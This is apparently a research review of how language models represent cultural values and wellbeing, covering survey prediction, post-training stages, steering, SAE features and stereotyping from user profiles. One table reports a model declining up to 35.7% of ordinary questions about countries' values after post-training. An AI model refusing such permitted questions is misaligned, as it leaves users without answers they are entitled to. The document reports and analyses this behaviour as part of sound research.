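Accuracy fell by 0.05 on average when Zahraei and colleagues asked the questions in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English. In Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English, even though people's real answers differ considerably between these countries. Under the culture-indexed hypothesis, using a local language should help the models, but here it seems to have made their answers depend less on the country.

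### When in training the mismatch arises

A model first learns from raw text. It then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and to favour the better of two answers in preference optimisation. Some models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to tasks that a program can check. The developers of OLMo-3 32B released a version from each stage, so Zahraei and colleagues could compare the versions on the sensitive questions.

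| Stage | Declined | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

After fine-tuning, the model declined more and more questions about these countries' values, but the answers it did give were no less accurate. Safety training doesn't inevitably make a model decline such questions. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, and was the most accurate of the 26 models on the sensitive ones.

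Average accuracy on these questions across all the models rose from 0.476 before post-training to 0.637 after supervised fine-tuning. It was 0.634 after preference optimisation and 0.658 in the final versions, so most of the gain came with fine-tuning. This agrees with *Value Drifts* (2025), which found that supervised fine-tuning moves a model's stances towards those in the example answers, and that preference optimisation with widely used datasets then changes them very little. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express similar values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When the researchers made pairs whose answers differed clearly in values, preference optimisation could override what the model had learned in fine-tuning.

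The example answers are therefore the most obvious place to look for a Western lean that post-training adds, and a developer who wanted to change a model's values could start there. Preference data would help only if it included real disagreements about values, such as two answers to the shopkeeper that rank duty and choice differently.

It is much less clear how much of the mismatch exists before post-training. Yu and colleagues found directions for moral concerns in models trained only on raw text, so some moral structure comes from that stage. But these models' low accuracy on survey questions may be due to how badly they follow instructions. A model might have learned a good deal about Algerian opinion from its training text and still continue a questionnaire with another question instead of an answer. Researchers could check this by training probes on such a model's activations and testing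 whether the probes recover the differences between countries. Zahraei and colleagues did this only for models that had already had some post-training.

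## What does a model take a good life to consist of?

Wellbeing is easier to study in detail than most values because surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and also about their income, health, family and beliefs. Researchers can estimate how much each of these matters to people's satisfaction and compare that with how much it affects a model's predictions of satisfaction. The first studies used a simpler test of whether a model could tell a pleasant experience from an unpleasant one.

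### Apples and laundry detergent

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) used pairs of short scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. In one pair, someone eats an apple in the first scenario and a laundry detergent capsule in the second, each time because it looks sweet, and finds it sour. The researchers used a model to compute one embedding for each scenario, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most. They needed labels only to learn which end of this direction was the pleasant one and where to set the cutoff.

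With one OpenAI model, this single direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time. BERT-large, an older model that other researchers had trained on all the labelled pairs, scored 74.6%. Pleasantness was therefore prominent in the OpenAI model's embedding, although nobody had trained the model to judge it. But 73.9% was unusually high. Averaged over prompts and model sizes, the four model families in the study scored between 53% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The dataset also helped, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge, because its scenarios differ mainly in how pleasant they are. This gave pleasantness a good chance of being the direction of greatest variation.

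A test like this can't reveal a cultural slant. The people who wrote and ranked the scenarios were told to judge as a typical American would. Other English-speaking workers then ranked them again, and the dataset's creators dropped sets that caused much disagreement. A pair on which Americans agree with each other but Nigerians disagree with them would stay in, with the American answer marked correct. If 3% of the pairs were like this, a judge who always answered as Nigerians do would still score 97%, so a model that scores 73.9% could have either idea of what is pleasant.

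More recent work confirms that models easily distinguish the pleasant from the unpleasant. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found that a linear probe on a model's first layers could separate pain from pleasure perfectly. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), emotion directions in two open models correlated with pleasantness ratings at 0.83 and 0.76. Sikora and colleagues found that pleasantness is also one of the parts of meaning that English and Polish share most.

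But a good life is more than a pleasant one. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a "wellbeing" probe built by contrasting sad-toned text with happy-toned text. A probe like this would rate the shopkeeper's life by how cheerfully he described it. In many countries, people don't even think the ideal person is as happy as possible.

### Guessing how satisfied people are

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini a much harder test, asking them to predict how satisfied individual people were with life. They used the answers of 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey. The models received a profile of each person that named their country and covered up to 46 items, such as age, income, health, religion and trust in the police.

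The researchers also fitted two kinds of regression to data from 80% of the people and tested them on the rest. The regressions were off by 1.37 points on average. GPT and Llama were off by 1.57 and Gemma by 1.80, with Claude in between. All the methods did worst on people with low satisfaction, whom a government would most want to find.

Someone who always guessed the overall average would be off by about 1.8 points, assuming the answers follow a bell curve with their actual standard deviation of 2.28. Compared with this rough baseline, GPT and Llama reduced the error by about half as much as regression did, and Gemma hardly reduced it. Gemma did badly partly because its predictions were too low overall. The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they averaged 6.0, when the real average was 7.0.

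The comparison favours regression, which learned from the satisfaction scores of about 51,000 people, while the models saw none. The models also had to answer on a scale from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1. A model that knew a person's answer $y$ and converted it correctly would be too low by

$$y - \frac{10}{9}(y-1) = \frac{10-y}{9}$$

which averages 0.33 points. The models may not have made this conversion, since none of them ever answered 0. But an error of this size would be comparable to the whole gap between the models and regression, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.43.

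### The weight of each circumstance

The weight a model gives each factor is more informative than the model's prediction errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues fitted the same regression to people's real answers and to each model's predictions, then compared each factor's weight, with the other factors held constant.

| Factor | In people's answers | In the models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling free to choose and in control | Strong | Too weak |
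| Income | Satisfaction rises steeply | Rises less |
| Education | Little or no effect | Strong, except in Claude |
| Believing that democracy is important | Some effect | Too strong |
| Unemployment | Lowers satisfaction | Lowers it too much |
| Poor health | Lowers satisfaction | Lowers it too much |

The researchers attribute this to models giving each factor the weight it has in public discussion. People often write about education as a mark of success and about unemployment as a personal disaster, so a model links both to satisfaction more strongly than they are linked in the survey data. This explanation is close to the bundle hypothesis about value concepts.

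Two of the errors could come from a single mistake. Suppose that satisfaction rises by 0.3 for each step of income and doesn't depend on schooling, and that each extra level of schooling brings one more step of income on average. A model might instead add 0.15 for each step of income and 0.15 for each level of schooling. It would be exactly right about the average person at every level of schooling. But it would underestimate the satisfaction of a shopkeeper at income step 7 with schooling level 2 by 0.75 points, and overestimate that of a graduate at income step 2 with schooling level 7 by the same amount. A model could learn such weights from true statements that educated people tend to be more satisfied, without any cultural stereotype.

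The weight on freedom is also a problem for the idea that the bundle is Western. Choosing one's own path is central to Western descriptions of a good life, so a Western bundle should give freedom too much weight, but all four models gave it too little. The survey may be partly responsible, because it asks about freedom immediately before satisfaction, both on a scale from 1 to 10. People who give similar numbers to consecutive questions would make freedom look more important than it is, which the models could not account for.

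### Flattened countries

After accounting for people's circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models predicted smaller differences, mostly within 0.5 points of the United States, and Llama's stayed within 0.2. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models predicted that they would be about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or slightly less.

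Some flattening is unavoidable when anyone predicts individual answers. Write a person's answer as

$$y = \hat{y} + e$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $e$ is the error. If $\hat{y}$ is the best guess that the profile allows, $e$ is unrelated to anything in the profile, so the guesses must vary less than the answers. The models' predictions had standard deviations of 1.07 to 1.36, against 2.28 for people. That looks like a severe loss of variety, but a regression with an average error of 1.37 would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 under the same bell-curve assumption.

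This kind of caution can't explain why the models understated the differences between countries. The profile includes the country, so the best guesses would be right on average for Mexicans and for Ethiopians. A regression fitted to those guesses would therefore show the same country differences as one fitted to the real answers. The models must have lacked information about these countries or failed to use it.

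The models may instead have lacked information about how people answer surveys, since national habits in using rating scales can also make averages differ. Pataranutaporn and colleagues reply that the differences recur across surveys, but differences caused by stable answering habits would recur too. The data for Iraq, one of the three lowest-scoring countries, also look wrong. Powdthavee (2026) reports in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* that many Iraqis' recorded satisfaction is nearly identical to their recorded position on the income scale. If this is a recording error, the models' failure to predict Iraq's low score is weak evidence of a flaw in the models.

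The models also made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training text from these places. This is plausible, but the errors may also be larger because satisfaction varies more in poor countries, which would make it harder for any method to predict. Earlier research that Powdthavee cites found that satisfaction becomes more equal as countries grow richer. Comparing the models' errors with those of regression in the same countries would help separate the two explanations.

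Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but all four models predicted nearly the same rise in both. They seem to have applied a single estimate of income's effect to every country. That estimate was too high for richer countries and too low for poorer ones, so it did not simply reflect the pattern in richer countries.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

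To find out how models reach conclusions about unfamiliar circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues invented some. They gave the models fake research papers which reported, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. Then they added one of seven statements to a person's profile. Two were the statements from the papers, and the other five formed a gradual path between them:

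1. Listen to unicorn voices daily
2. Hear messages from mythical beings
3. Detect whispers from fairy friends
4. Sense the secrets of legendary beings
5. Befriend creatures that speak riddles
6. Keep an ancient dragon as a pet
7. Have a dinosaur companion

The papers didn't mention the middle five, but predictions from GPT and Gemma fell smoothly along the path. Llama's fell less regularly. Claude's also fell, but too little to distinguish them from the predictions of a model that had seen no fake research. When the papers claimed the opposite, the slope reversed. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope.

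Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that models rely on similarity of language rather than on understanding. Their experiment shows that three of the models extend a claim to similar cases. This doesn't show that the models lack understanding, because a sensible person who believed that dinosaur companions make people unhappy would probably have doubts about dragons too. "Keep an ancient dragon as a pet" and "Have a dinosaur companion" also have almost no words in common, so the models followed something closer to similarity of meaning than of wording. Researchers could separate the effects of meaning and wording by comparing "have a dinosaur companion" with "have lost a dinosaur companion", which has nearly the same words but a very different meaning.

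Reasoning by resemblance can still cause harm when the known cases come from one part of the world. A model may have learned from Western texts to associate living with one's parents at forty with unemployment and loneliness. It may then apply that association to the shopkeeper, whose household resembles those cases only superficially.

### One sentence about Africa

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tried to correct an error by supplying a fact. Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more so, when they were much less satisfied. The researchers added one sentence stating that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower satisfaction than people in many other regions.

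Claude's predictions for all four countries fell below those for the United States, and its errors for the four shrank substantially, though a gap remained. But its errors also changed for places the sentence doesn't mention, including Latin America, Japan and Canada. It also weighted people's individual circumstances differently.

The added sentence is a stereotype in the neutral sense, since it describes what is typical of a region and Claude applied it to people from there. It made the predictions more accurate on average, but it could not help Claude tell a satisfied Kenyan from a dissatisfied one.

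### Newer models

Powdthavee, who co-wrote the 64-country study, tested six models from 2026 on the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries. This time the models answered on the survey's own scale. The table shows the rise in average satisfaction for each of the ten income steps, and the average standard deviation among people on the same step.

| | Rise per step of income | Spread within a step |
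|---|---|---|
| People | 0.217 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 |

The older models gave income too little weight, and the newer ones seem to give it slightly too much, but the two results measure different things. The earlier study held education, health and the rest of the profile constant, while the newer figures are simple slopes, which include the effects of whatever else richer people have. Powdthavee came closer to isolating income by varying only income, across all ten steps, for each of 2,000 people. The satisfaction Claude predicted then rose by 0.154 per step. There is no equivalent figure for people, so it remains unclear whether Claude gives income the right weight. Powdthavee compares average satisfaction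 only across income steps, so it doesn't show whether the newer models still overrate education.

Satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among most richer people. All six models reproduced this pattern, so they were not giving every poor person the same low score, but their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek still reproduced it when Powdthavee removed income from the profiles, so the pattern must have come from other details, such as hardship or occupation. Regression predictions also varied less than people's answers and kept much of the pattern, which suggests that the narrower spread comes largely from predicting one person at a time.

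Although models can give too little weight to a person's country when predicting satisfaction, they may rely on it too much when predicting opinions. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports this overreliance when models stood in for respondents to the European Social Survey.

### Forecasting an answer and judging a life

The evidence for the bundle hypothesis comes mainly from the four older models. They put nearly the same weight on income in every country, made little use of the country given in the profile, and made several errors that match what people say in public about success. A model that had several cultures' concepts and selected between them by context should have weighted the parts of a good life differently when the profile said "Ethiopia".

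But the bundle hypothesis is about one culture's associations, and it is hard to say which culture that would be. Parents praise education in Lagos and Seoul as much as in Boston. The models underrated freedom, which Western writers prize, and their estimates of how much income matters didn't match either rich or poor countries.

A deeper objection is that predicting a satisfaction score doesn't require a concept of wellbeing. Regression made the best predictions even though it has no such concept. Someone who understood the shopkeeper's life perfectly might still guess his score wrongly if they didn't know whether people in his town consider it boastful to choose a 9. A model could also predict correctly that he would choose an 8, then advise him to leave the shop because it thought he had given up too much. The survey results are therefore good evidence of what models believe makes people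 report satisfaction, but much weaker evidence of what they would count as a good life.

### Choosing between whole lives

Choosing between two lives comes closer to judging them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), about 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 read pairs of life stories and said which life they would prefer. Each story was a few paragraphs long and covered work, family, friends, income and death. The researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They finished questioning GPT-5.4 before the human results were published, so it could not have memorised them.

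Two Americans who read the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given American 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned first. It did better than another person partly because it is more consistent. People who saw the same pair again weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time. After adjusting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life that most Americans really preferred in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, though with wide margins of error.

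GPT-5.4's trade-offs were also fairly close to people's. In income terms, it valued a longer life about 45% more than people did and the absence of hardship at work about 31% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, it valued a longer life more than twice as much as people did, a clear difference. GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI model in the 64-country study, matched people's preferences less well, so some of that study's results may reflect the weakness of older models rather than a lasting feature of how models learn what a good life is.

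All the respondents were American, so both the bundle hypothesis and the shared-core hypothesis predict a match with them. GPT-5.4 also seems to predict the typical American's preferences better than any particular American's. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair of lives, one person in five really prefers the one that the majority rejects. GPT-5.4's predictions did not improve meaningfully when they gave it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, or when they added the person's attitudes to money, work, risk and long life.

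## Does adapting a model to a culture replace one stereotype with another?

Developers who want a model to suit people outside the West can tell it where the user comes from, steer its activations towards a culture, or train it on answers from people who live there. Each method can move the model away from its Western defaults, but it could also move the model towards a stereotype of the other culture, as seems to have happened with the advice for Japanese users. The risk depends partly on what the model already represents about that culture.

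### Features for fourteen cultures

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features tied to 14 cultures, including those of China, Greece, Ethiopia and the Indian state of Assam. They used about 1,500 questions per culture from two opinion surveys and two datasets on etiquette and everyday life, and gave each feature two scores for each culture $C$:

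$$\nu = \mu_C - \mu_{\text{others}}, \qquad \Delta = \mu_C - \mu_{\text{unnamed}}$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the feature's average activation on questions that name the culture, $\mu_{\text{others}}$ its average on questions about the other 13 cultures, and $\mu_{\text{unnamed}}$ its average on the same questions without the cultural information. A feature with two high scores counts as selective for the culture. For example, one feature in layer 20 was far more active for China than for any other culture.

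Zou and colleagues found that many of the top features stayed the same when they reworded the questions. When they removed the ten most active features at layer 23 of Gemma-2 9B, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the cultures fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Removing ten random features barely changed its accuracy. They conclude that models encode cultural knowledge as abstract meaning rather than surface patterns.

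But a feature that only detected that the question was about China would pass all of these tests. The score $\Delta$ is higher for features that respond when a prompt names the culture, and the reworded questions still name it. The removal experiment has the same problem. One question asks for the most famous traditional sport in the UK and offers ping pong, silat, soccer and wrestling. If the removal left the model's information about each country's sports intact but erased which country the question was about, the model would score at chance, which is 0.25 with four options and not far from 0.31.

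The features probably identify the country, which the model needs to answer, but they may contain nothing about what people there value. The wrong answers could be more informative. If a model without its British features starts answering for Spain or Indonesia, it has lost the information about which country the question concerns but still has the knowledge of what people there value.

### Olive oil and tea

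In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries, rewrote them without the country names, and trained a linear probe to identify the country from Gemma-2 9B's activations. The probe's average F1 was 53%, compared with about 4.5% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about the country even when the statement doesn't name it, although a dish or a city can identify a country almost as easily as its name.

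The features that best distinguished the countries are mostly about things a travel guide would cover. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil. A tea feature is active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. India has a feature for its food and institutions, Japan has one for its government, and Russia has one for sanctions. Japan, South Korea and Thailand share a feature for places in China. None of the examples Khanuja and colleagues discuss is about what people owe their parents or what makes a life go well.

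This may be because the method selects features that tell countries apart, so it leaves out those that most countries share. The steering vector is the average for one country minus the average for all the others, which removes the shared part again. This comparison closely resembles the ratio Bordalo and colleagues use to explain stereotypes. Steering a model with this vector makes it write more about whatever distinguishes the country in English text. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too hard could produce caricatures.

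*The Culture Within* (2026) describes an experiment that is more closely related to values. Some prompts named a country and stated a norm that contradicted what is usual there, to test whether the model would resist the stated norm. One feature in a Qwen model was active on 0.2% of prompts without cultural evidence, 12% of those that only named a country, and 60% of those with a contradictory norm. The feature must therefore depend on some information about the country's norms as well as its name. But such features were far better at predicting whether the model would resist than at controlling it, and Qwen was the only model in which a few of them contained most of the signal.

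### Naming a country or steering towards it

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when the question specifies pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found the same gap across several models and languages. The models could give the local answer but often didn't unless the prompt named the country. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap.

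Naming the country also has a drawback. The researchers had five models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" made the stories more alike in every model, though in GPT-4o the difference was too small to be sure of. A language model acting as judge also rated these stories as more stereotyped.

They then tried steering Gemma 2 9B instead, using a vector built by contrasting prompts that named the country with prompts that didn't. The table shows their results averaged over four kinds of question and five languages.

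| | Language only | Country named | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local answers | 59% | 89% | 73% |
| Similarity between stories | 0.331 | 0.372 | 0.338 |

Compared with naming the country, steering produced nearly half the gain in local answers but less than a fifth of the increase in similarity. Its weaker effect therefore doesn't seem to explain why it preserves variety, although the two tests may have used different steering strengths. The judge found the steered stories less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those with the country named, but no readers from Turkey or Bangladesh checked this.

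Part of the steering vector is shared across countries. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered towards Turkey with the average of the other countries' vectors, the share of local answers rose from 56% to 68%, almost as high as with Turkey's own vector (70%). Much of the vector therefore seems to mean something like "answer for the place this language suggests". The culture-indexed hypothesis requires this kind of selection mechanism, but the questions were mostly about names, cities and everyday facts, so it is unclear whether the mechanism also selects values.

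Other comparisons of steering with naming are less reliable. In Khanuja and colleagues' study, two language models judged steered stories more faithful to the culture than stories with the country named in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. But the researchers had chosen the steering strength for each country by looking for one that outscored naming on cultural measures, which biases the comparison in favour of steering. The steered stories also contained rarer cultural details, but a story can include such details and still stereotype people. A story about a Thai family, for example, can feature an obscure festival and portray the family only through it.

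Zou and colleagues report that steering also outscored naming on their multiple-choice questions, 0.66 to 0.63 in Llama and 0.64 to 0.60 in Gemma. Averaging their published scores for the eight cultures gives a smaller advantage, 0.650 to 0.646 in Llama and 0.616 to 0.593 in Gemma.

### Values that move together

Steering towards a value instead of a country might avoid stereotyped details such as olive oil. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried this in three small models, using the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They wrote 600 dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They built the steering vectors from half the dilemmas and tested them on the other half.

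Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. The researchers measured this with the ratio

$$E = \frac{|\text{shift along the other axis}|}{|\text{shift along the intended axis}|}$$

which would be 0 if the axes were independent. It averaged between 0.72 and 0.81 in the three models. Combining steering with a description of the target country's values reduced it to between 0.53 and 0.74.

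Among real countries, the two axes have a correlation of 0.474, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models reflect this. But the link seems to be stronger in the models. If both axes have the same spread, a country that is one unit more secular than average should be only 0.474 units more self-expressive, whereas steering caused an unintended shift at least 1.5 times that size. This comparison is rough because it ignores the direction of the unintended shift and depends on how the axes are scaled. Still, many stereotypes work by applying a real correlation too strongly. A developer who steered a model towards traditional values for a devout user might also make it respond as if she cared little about signing petitions or trusting strangers.

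### Can a developer remove only the stereotypes?

Ideally, we could remove whatever makes a model stereotype and keep its cultural knowledge. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) follows stereotypes about age, disability, gender and three other categories through three models, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to choose who was uncomfortable using the phone. With no further information, Llama-3.1 8B chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the story added that the grandson was the one struggling, the model still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

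The researchers trained probes to distinguish a question followed by the correct answer from the same question followed by the stereotyped one. The probes worked best in the middle layers. To find where this information affects the answer, they compared a run expected to go right with one expected to go wrong, and estimated the influence of each layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{Attr}(\ell) \approx \nabla_{a_\ell} m \cdot \left(a_\ell^{\text{right}} - a_\ell^{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

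where $a_\ell$ is the activation at that layer and $m$ is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival. The gradient $\nabla_{a_\ell} m$ measures how much a small change in the activation would change that lead. Influence peaked at the last layer in all three models, later than the probes' peak by 36% to 53% of the model's depth.

This gap is a good reason not to choose where to intervene by probe accuracy alone, but it's less informative about stereotypes than it looks. A peak at the last layer is unsurprising because that layer feeds directly into the answer. The stereotyped answers also contradicted the stories, so the probes may have detected the contradiction.

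Removing SAE features one at a time was a more direct test, and it could make a model more biased or less. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across the languages tested, and none had similar effects across social categories. The result also depended on the SAE. For disability, removing features from Llama made it more biased on average with one SAE and had almost no effect with another. A developer therefore can't expect to find one feature for stereotyping and remove it. Tumurchuluun and colleagues didn't test national stereotypes, but nothing in their results suggests that those would be easier to remove.

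### A thousand people and their profiles

Developers usually adapt a model by giving it a user profile. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps the model serve the individual or only the individual's group. They gave seven models 55 questions from the WVS, first without a profile and then with profiles of 1,000 people who had answered the survey. The published profile template lists age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent. A profile of the shopkeeper would omit his country and the fact that he took over the shop because his father could no longer run it.

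The first of their two main measures is fit. For each user $u$, it is the correlation $\rho$ between the model's answers $m_u$ and the person's own answers $h_u$, averaged over all users $U$:

$$\text{Fit} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \rho(m_u, h_u)$$

The second is the homogenization rate, the share of users for whom the model's answers are closer to the typical answers of their group than their own answers are:

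$$\text{Rate} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{1}\Big[\lVert m_u - c_g\rVert < \lVert h_u - c_g\rVert\Big]$$

Here $c_g$ is the group's centre (its median answer to each question), and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers computed the rate for groups defined by each of six characteristics, such as age or education, and averaged the six results. For a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another member of the same group and got about 50%.

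| Model | Fit without profile | Fit with profile | Rate with profile | Rate with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% | 47% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 67% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% | 72% |

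Profiles improved fit for five of the seven models, by a large amount for the two that had fitted worst without a profile and by a small amount for the other three. In all five, the rate with a profile was above the baseline. To check whether the models were moving towards the user's own group, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recomputed the rate. For these five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than shuffled ones on all six characteristics. They conclude that the models improved by replacing individuals with a group prototype.

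### The best guess from a profile

The main objection is that a model that knows only a person's group should guess near the group's centre. Suppose five members of a group answer a question with 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that can't tell them apart does best by guessing 5 for everyone, which misses by 1.6 points on average. That guess is at the centre, so it is closer to the centre than four of the five people's answers, and the rate is 80%. With 55 questions, hardly anyone gives the typical answer every time, so the best predictor that knows only the group would have a rate near 100%.

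A model could lower the rate to about 50% over many questions by copying the answers of random group members. It would then appear to stereotype less but would serve people worse. In this example, drawing at random from the five answers would miss by 2.2 points on average.

The human baseline can't be a target for a good predictor. It compares two members of the same group, and neither is more likely to be closer to the centre than the other, so the result would be about 50% for any group, whatever its values.

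Zhong and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5 7B had a rate of 69% even though its fit fell from 0.599 to 0.550, which they think rules out accuracy as the cause. This shows that a high rate isn't a reliable sign of good prediction. But an attempt to predict answers accurately can still fail, for instance because the model is wrong about what middle-aged clerks believe. Qwen2.5 7B is also an awkward example, because its result in the shuffling test was significant for only three of the six characteristics, so it may have moved largely towards answers typical of people in general.

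The study's supplementary results give better evidence of stereotyping. A predictor that got each group's average right would also get the differences between groups right, however cautious it was about individuals. Five of the models exaggerated these differences: QwQ-32B by 77%, Qwen2.5 72B by 46%, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B by about 40%, and Llama-3.1 70B by only 3%. Optimizing for accurate predictions doesn't explain this exaggeration. GPT-5.1, however, slightly understated the differences even though its rate was 81%, which is much more like ordinary caution than stereotyping.

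People exaggerate group differences too. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), participants interpreted abstract art and inkblots, and their demographics barely predicted what they saw. When they guessed how members of a group would respond, they moderately exaggerated the small real differences but kept much of the variety in the real responses. The models' stereotypes differed from people's in structure and content as well as in strength.

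To find out whether a model captures anything individual, one could remove the group from both sets of answers and correlate what is left:

$$\rho\left(m_u - c_g,\; h_u - c_g\right)$$

with $c_g$ now the centre for people who share the same profile. A model that knew only the profile would score about zero, and a model that had learned something about the person would score higher. Unlike the homogenization rate, this can't be improved by adding random variety.

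### From a profile to a conversation

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments, in which the same facts came up gradually. The rate fell for every model, and the average dropped from 66% to 44%. They suggest that a short list of labels triggers a prototype, while a conversation supplies enough individual detail to override it.

However, the conversations couldn't supply much true detail about these people. GPT-5 played the users from their demographic profiles, so it invented anything it added about their worries or plans. A model that moves away from the group's centre because of invented details isn't moving towards the real person. Fit was indeed lower with dialogue than with a profile for five of the seven models, about the same for Llama-3.1 8B, and higher only for Qwen2.5 7B. The instructions also differed. Models given a profile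 had to personalise their responses, while models given a dialogue had to adopt the user's perspective, which is a clearer request to predict the user's answers.

Real conversations are better evidence. With 80 conversations from the PRISM dataset, three of four models gave answers further from the group's centre when they read the conversation than when they read a profile. The fourth model's answers moved in the same direction, but not significantly. This shows that reading a conversation reduces the group's influence on the answers, though an answer further from the group's centre isn't necessarily closer to the person's own views.

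In the invented career dialogues, the amount of conversation needed to lower the rate varied greatly between models. GPT-5.1's rate was still 81% after three turns and fell to 24% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell steadily, from 79% with a profile to 37% after five turns. Qwen2.5 72B's stayed above 70% throughout.

In a small additional test, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 each person's profile along with statements taken from their survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%. The researchers read this as a warning that an assistant's memory could strengthen stereotypes, because such values are correlated with demographics. But the statements were true of the individual, so the predictions might also have become more accurate, and the homogenization rate can't distinguish greater accuracy from stronger stereotyping.

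### Training on a country's answers

The remaining option is to train the model itself. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Uruguay and New Zealand. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of other respondents, whose country, age, sex, class, education and marital status the prompt described. The researchers scored alignment as the average similarity between a model's answer and the real person's, and defined diversity as

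$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - S\big(M(q \mid p_i),\, M(q \mid p_j)\big)\right]$$

where $M(q \mid p)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ in the role of person $p$, the two people come from different countries, and $S$ is the similarity of their answers.

Training raised alignment in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity, which was 37.9 for real people, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model. The trained models had almost stopped distinguishing between respondents. They used an average of between 1.1 and 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data made little difference, so their answers weren't responsible for the uniformity.

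Here too, some of the gap between models and people comes from how diversity is measured. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries choose option A and 40% choose B. Two people picked at random, one from each country, would disagree 48% of the time, even though the countries are identical. A model that had learned these percentages perfectly would have a diversity of zero if it always gave the most likely answer, as Zhang and colleagues had their models do. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, which no model could show under this procedure. But the models also gave their most likely answer before training, so the procedure alone doesn't explain why their diversity fell.

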